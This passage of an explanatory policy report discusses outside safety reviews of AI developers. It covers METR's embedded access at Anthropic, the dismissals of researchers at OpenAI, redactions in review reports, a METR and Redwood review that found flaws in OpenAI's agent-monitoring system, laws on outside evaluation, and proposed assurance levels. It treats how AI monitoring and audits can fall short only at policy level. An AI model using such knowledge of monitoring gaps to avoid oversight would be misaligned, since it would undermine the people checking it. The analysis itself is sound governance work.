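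The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled hearing that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. Balesni later described watching outside auditors negotiate that week for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more. All three see the November agreements as a retreat from his promise.

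Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to know which account is right. OpenAI could have had good grounds for the dismissals, since a company that shares secrets with reviewers has to control how its staff share them. The researchers would have reason to present an ordinary breach of the rules as a dispute about safety.

Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly with reviewers. OpenAI employees now know that three colleagues who worked with METR lost their jobs after a dispute about what they shared. If the rules leave any doubt, the safest choice for an employee is to say less, and a reviewer can't tell when someone has withheld a warning. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had also discouraged disagreement inside the company. Nobody has measured whether staff have become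 more guarded.

A developer can reduce this danger by writing down what employees may tell a reviewer and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic took a step towards this by encouraging employees to treat METR's researchers as colleagues. Its policy also protects staff who report breaches of the policy through the company's own channels, but this is not an explicit promise to protect someone who takes a concern to METR first.

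### What the redactions removed

A review with excellent access can still leave the public with little to check, as METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research shows. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but most of METR's best evidence was not made public.

This project was separate from the embedded evaluation and gave METR weaker publication rights. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, internal surveys, and data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything in the report, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could disclose what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

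One of the most worrying conclusions in METR's report was that METR had found no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge whether METR overlooked one. NDTV reports that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

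Some of what remained was the weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, for example, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

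Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

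Anthropic's leaders received all 100 pages, so the redactions did not limit how much the report could improve their reasoning. The redactions did weaken the other way review can help, the threat of embarrassment, because investors, competitors and governments saw much less. One compromise would be to give the full report to a public body that can keep secrets. Thezvi suggests that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the report.

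Other reviews have lost less to redaction. For its report on AI agents inside four developers, METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the conclusions, except where noted. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and assessed whether the cuts were justified.

A reviewer's right to disclose redactions is valuable even if the redacted text stays secret. Suppose 20 of 100 reviews are unfavourable. Developers block half of these, and also block five favourable reviews for genuine confidentiality reasons. If nobody learns about the blocked reviews, the public sees 85, of which only 12% are unfavourable. If reviewers can announce that a developer blocked publication, readers can work out that a blocked review is unfavourable two times in three (10 of 15). Blocking an unfavourable review then protects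 the developer's reputation much less.

METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on how it monitors its AI agents but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the reviewers could not independently disclose whether it had. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future.

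A developer can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, leaving nothing to redact. Anthropic's February argument on automated research contained no specific redactions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. A rule that covers only redactions would miss such omissions, which is a good reason to let reviewers ask for material beyond the report.

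### What governments require

Governments have so far left most of these terms to the companies. The 2025 EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, as well as running their own tests. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers that search early but cannot find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, although the EU law behind the code is binding. The commitment mainly covers model testing, so a developer could meet it without letting outsiders assess its whole safety argument.

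California's SB 53, also from 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. As enacted, the law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

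The 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between the US government and AI companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" and presents its four new agreements as supporting that commitment. Its description could fit either a six-week study with a short public summary or a permanent team with full access.

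### Proposals for stronger terms

The day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR published its own proposal for such arrangements. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meets the request for openness fairly well but falls short on private interviews.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors would continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

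Current arrangements would be hard to place on this scale because each is strong in some respects and weak in others. METR's presence at Anthropic is continuous, as at the highest level, but it relies on the company's cooperation. Apollo will have good access to training records, but it may need OpenAI to confirm what employees say, which is a poor safeguard against deception by OpenAI. A label would therefore have to depend on the weakest important term of the arrangement. Otherwise, a developer could earn a high level by granting broad access while tightly restricting what the reviewer may publish.

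Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, address the narrower question of whether a company is following its own safety policy. They set out options for who conducts the review, what information the reviewer uses, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what becomes public, how findings affect development and release, and when reviews take place. For each, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start small and strengthen its reviews later.

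They also note that a compliance review could expose confidential information, take money and staff time, and damage the reputation of a company that agreed to it voluntarily. They think practices from other industries could reduce these problems but not remove them.

A reviewer's findings depend heavily on what information they see. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's written procedures could have concluded that its biological weapons filters were running everywhere. Checking the systems themselves might have quickly revealed the 11-month gap. Anthropic's policy does not specify how deeply its yearly compliance reviewer must look.

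Compliance reviews could also make up for the lack of a duty to respond to reviewers. A developer's policy could require it to answer its reviewers publicly, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and to set a deadline for each change it accepts. The next compliance reviewer could then check whether the developer had made the changes.
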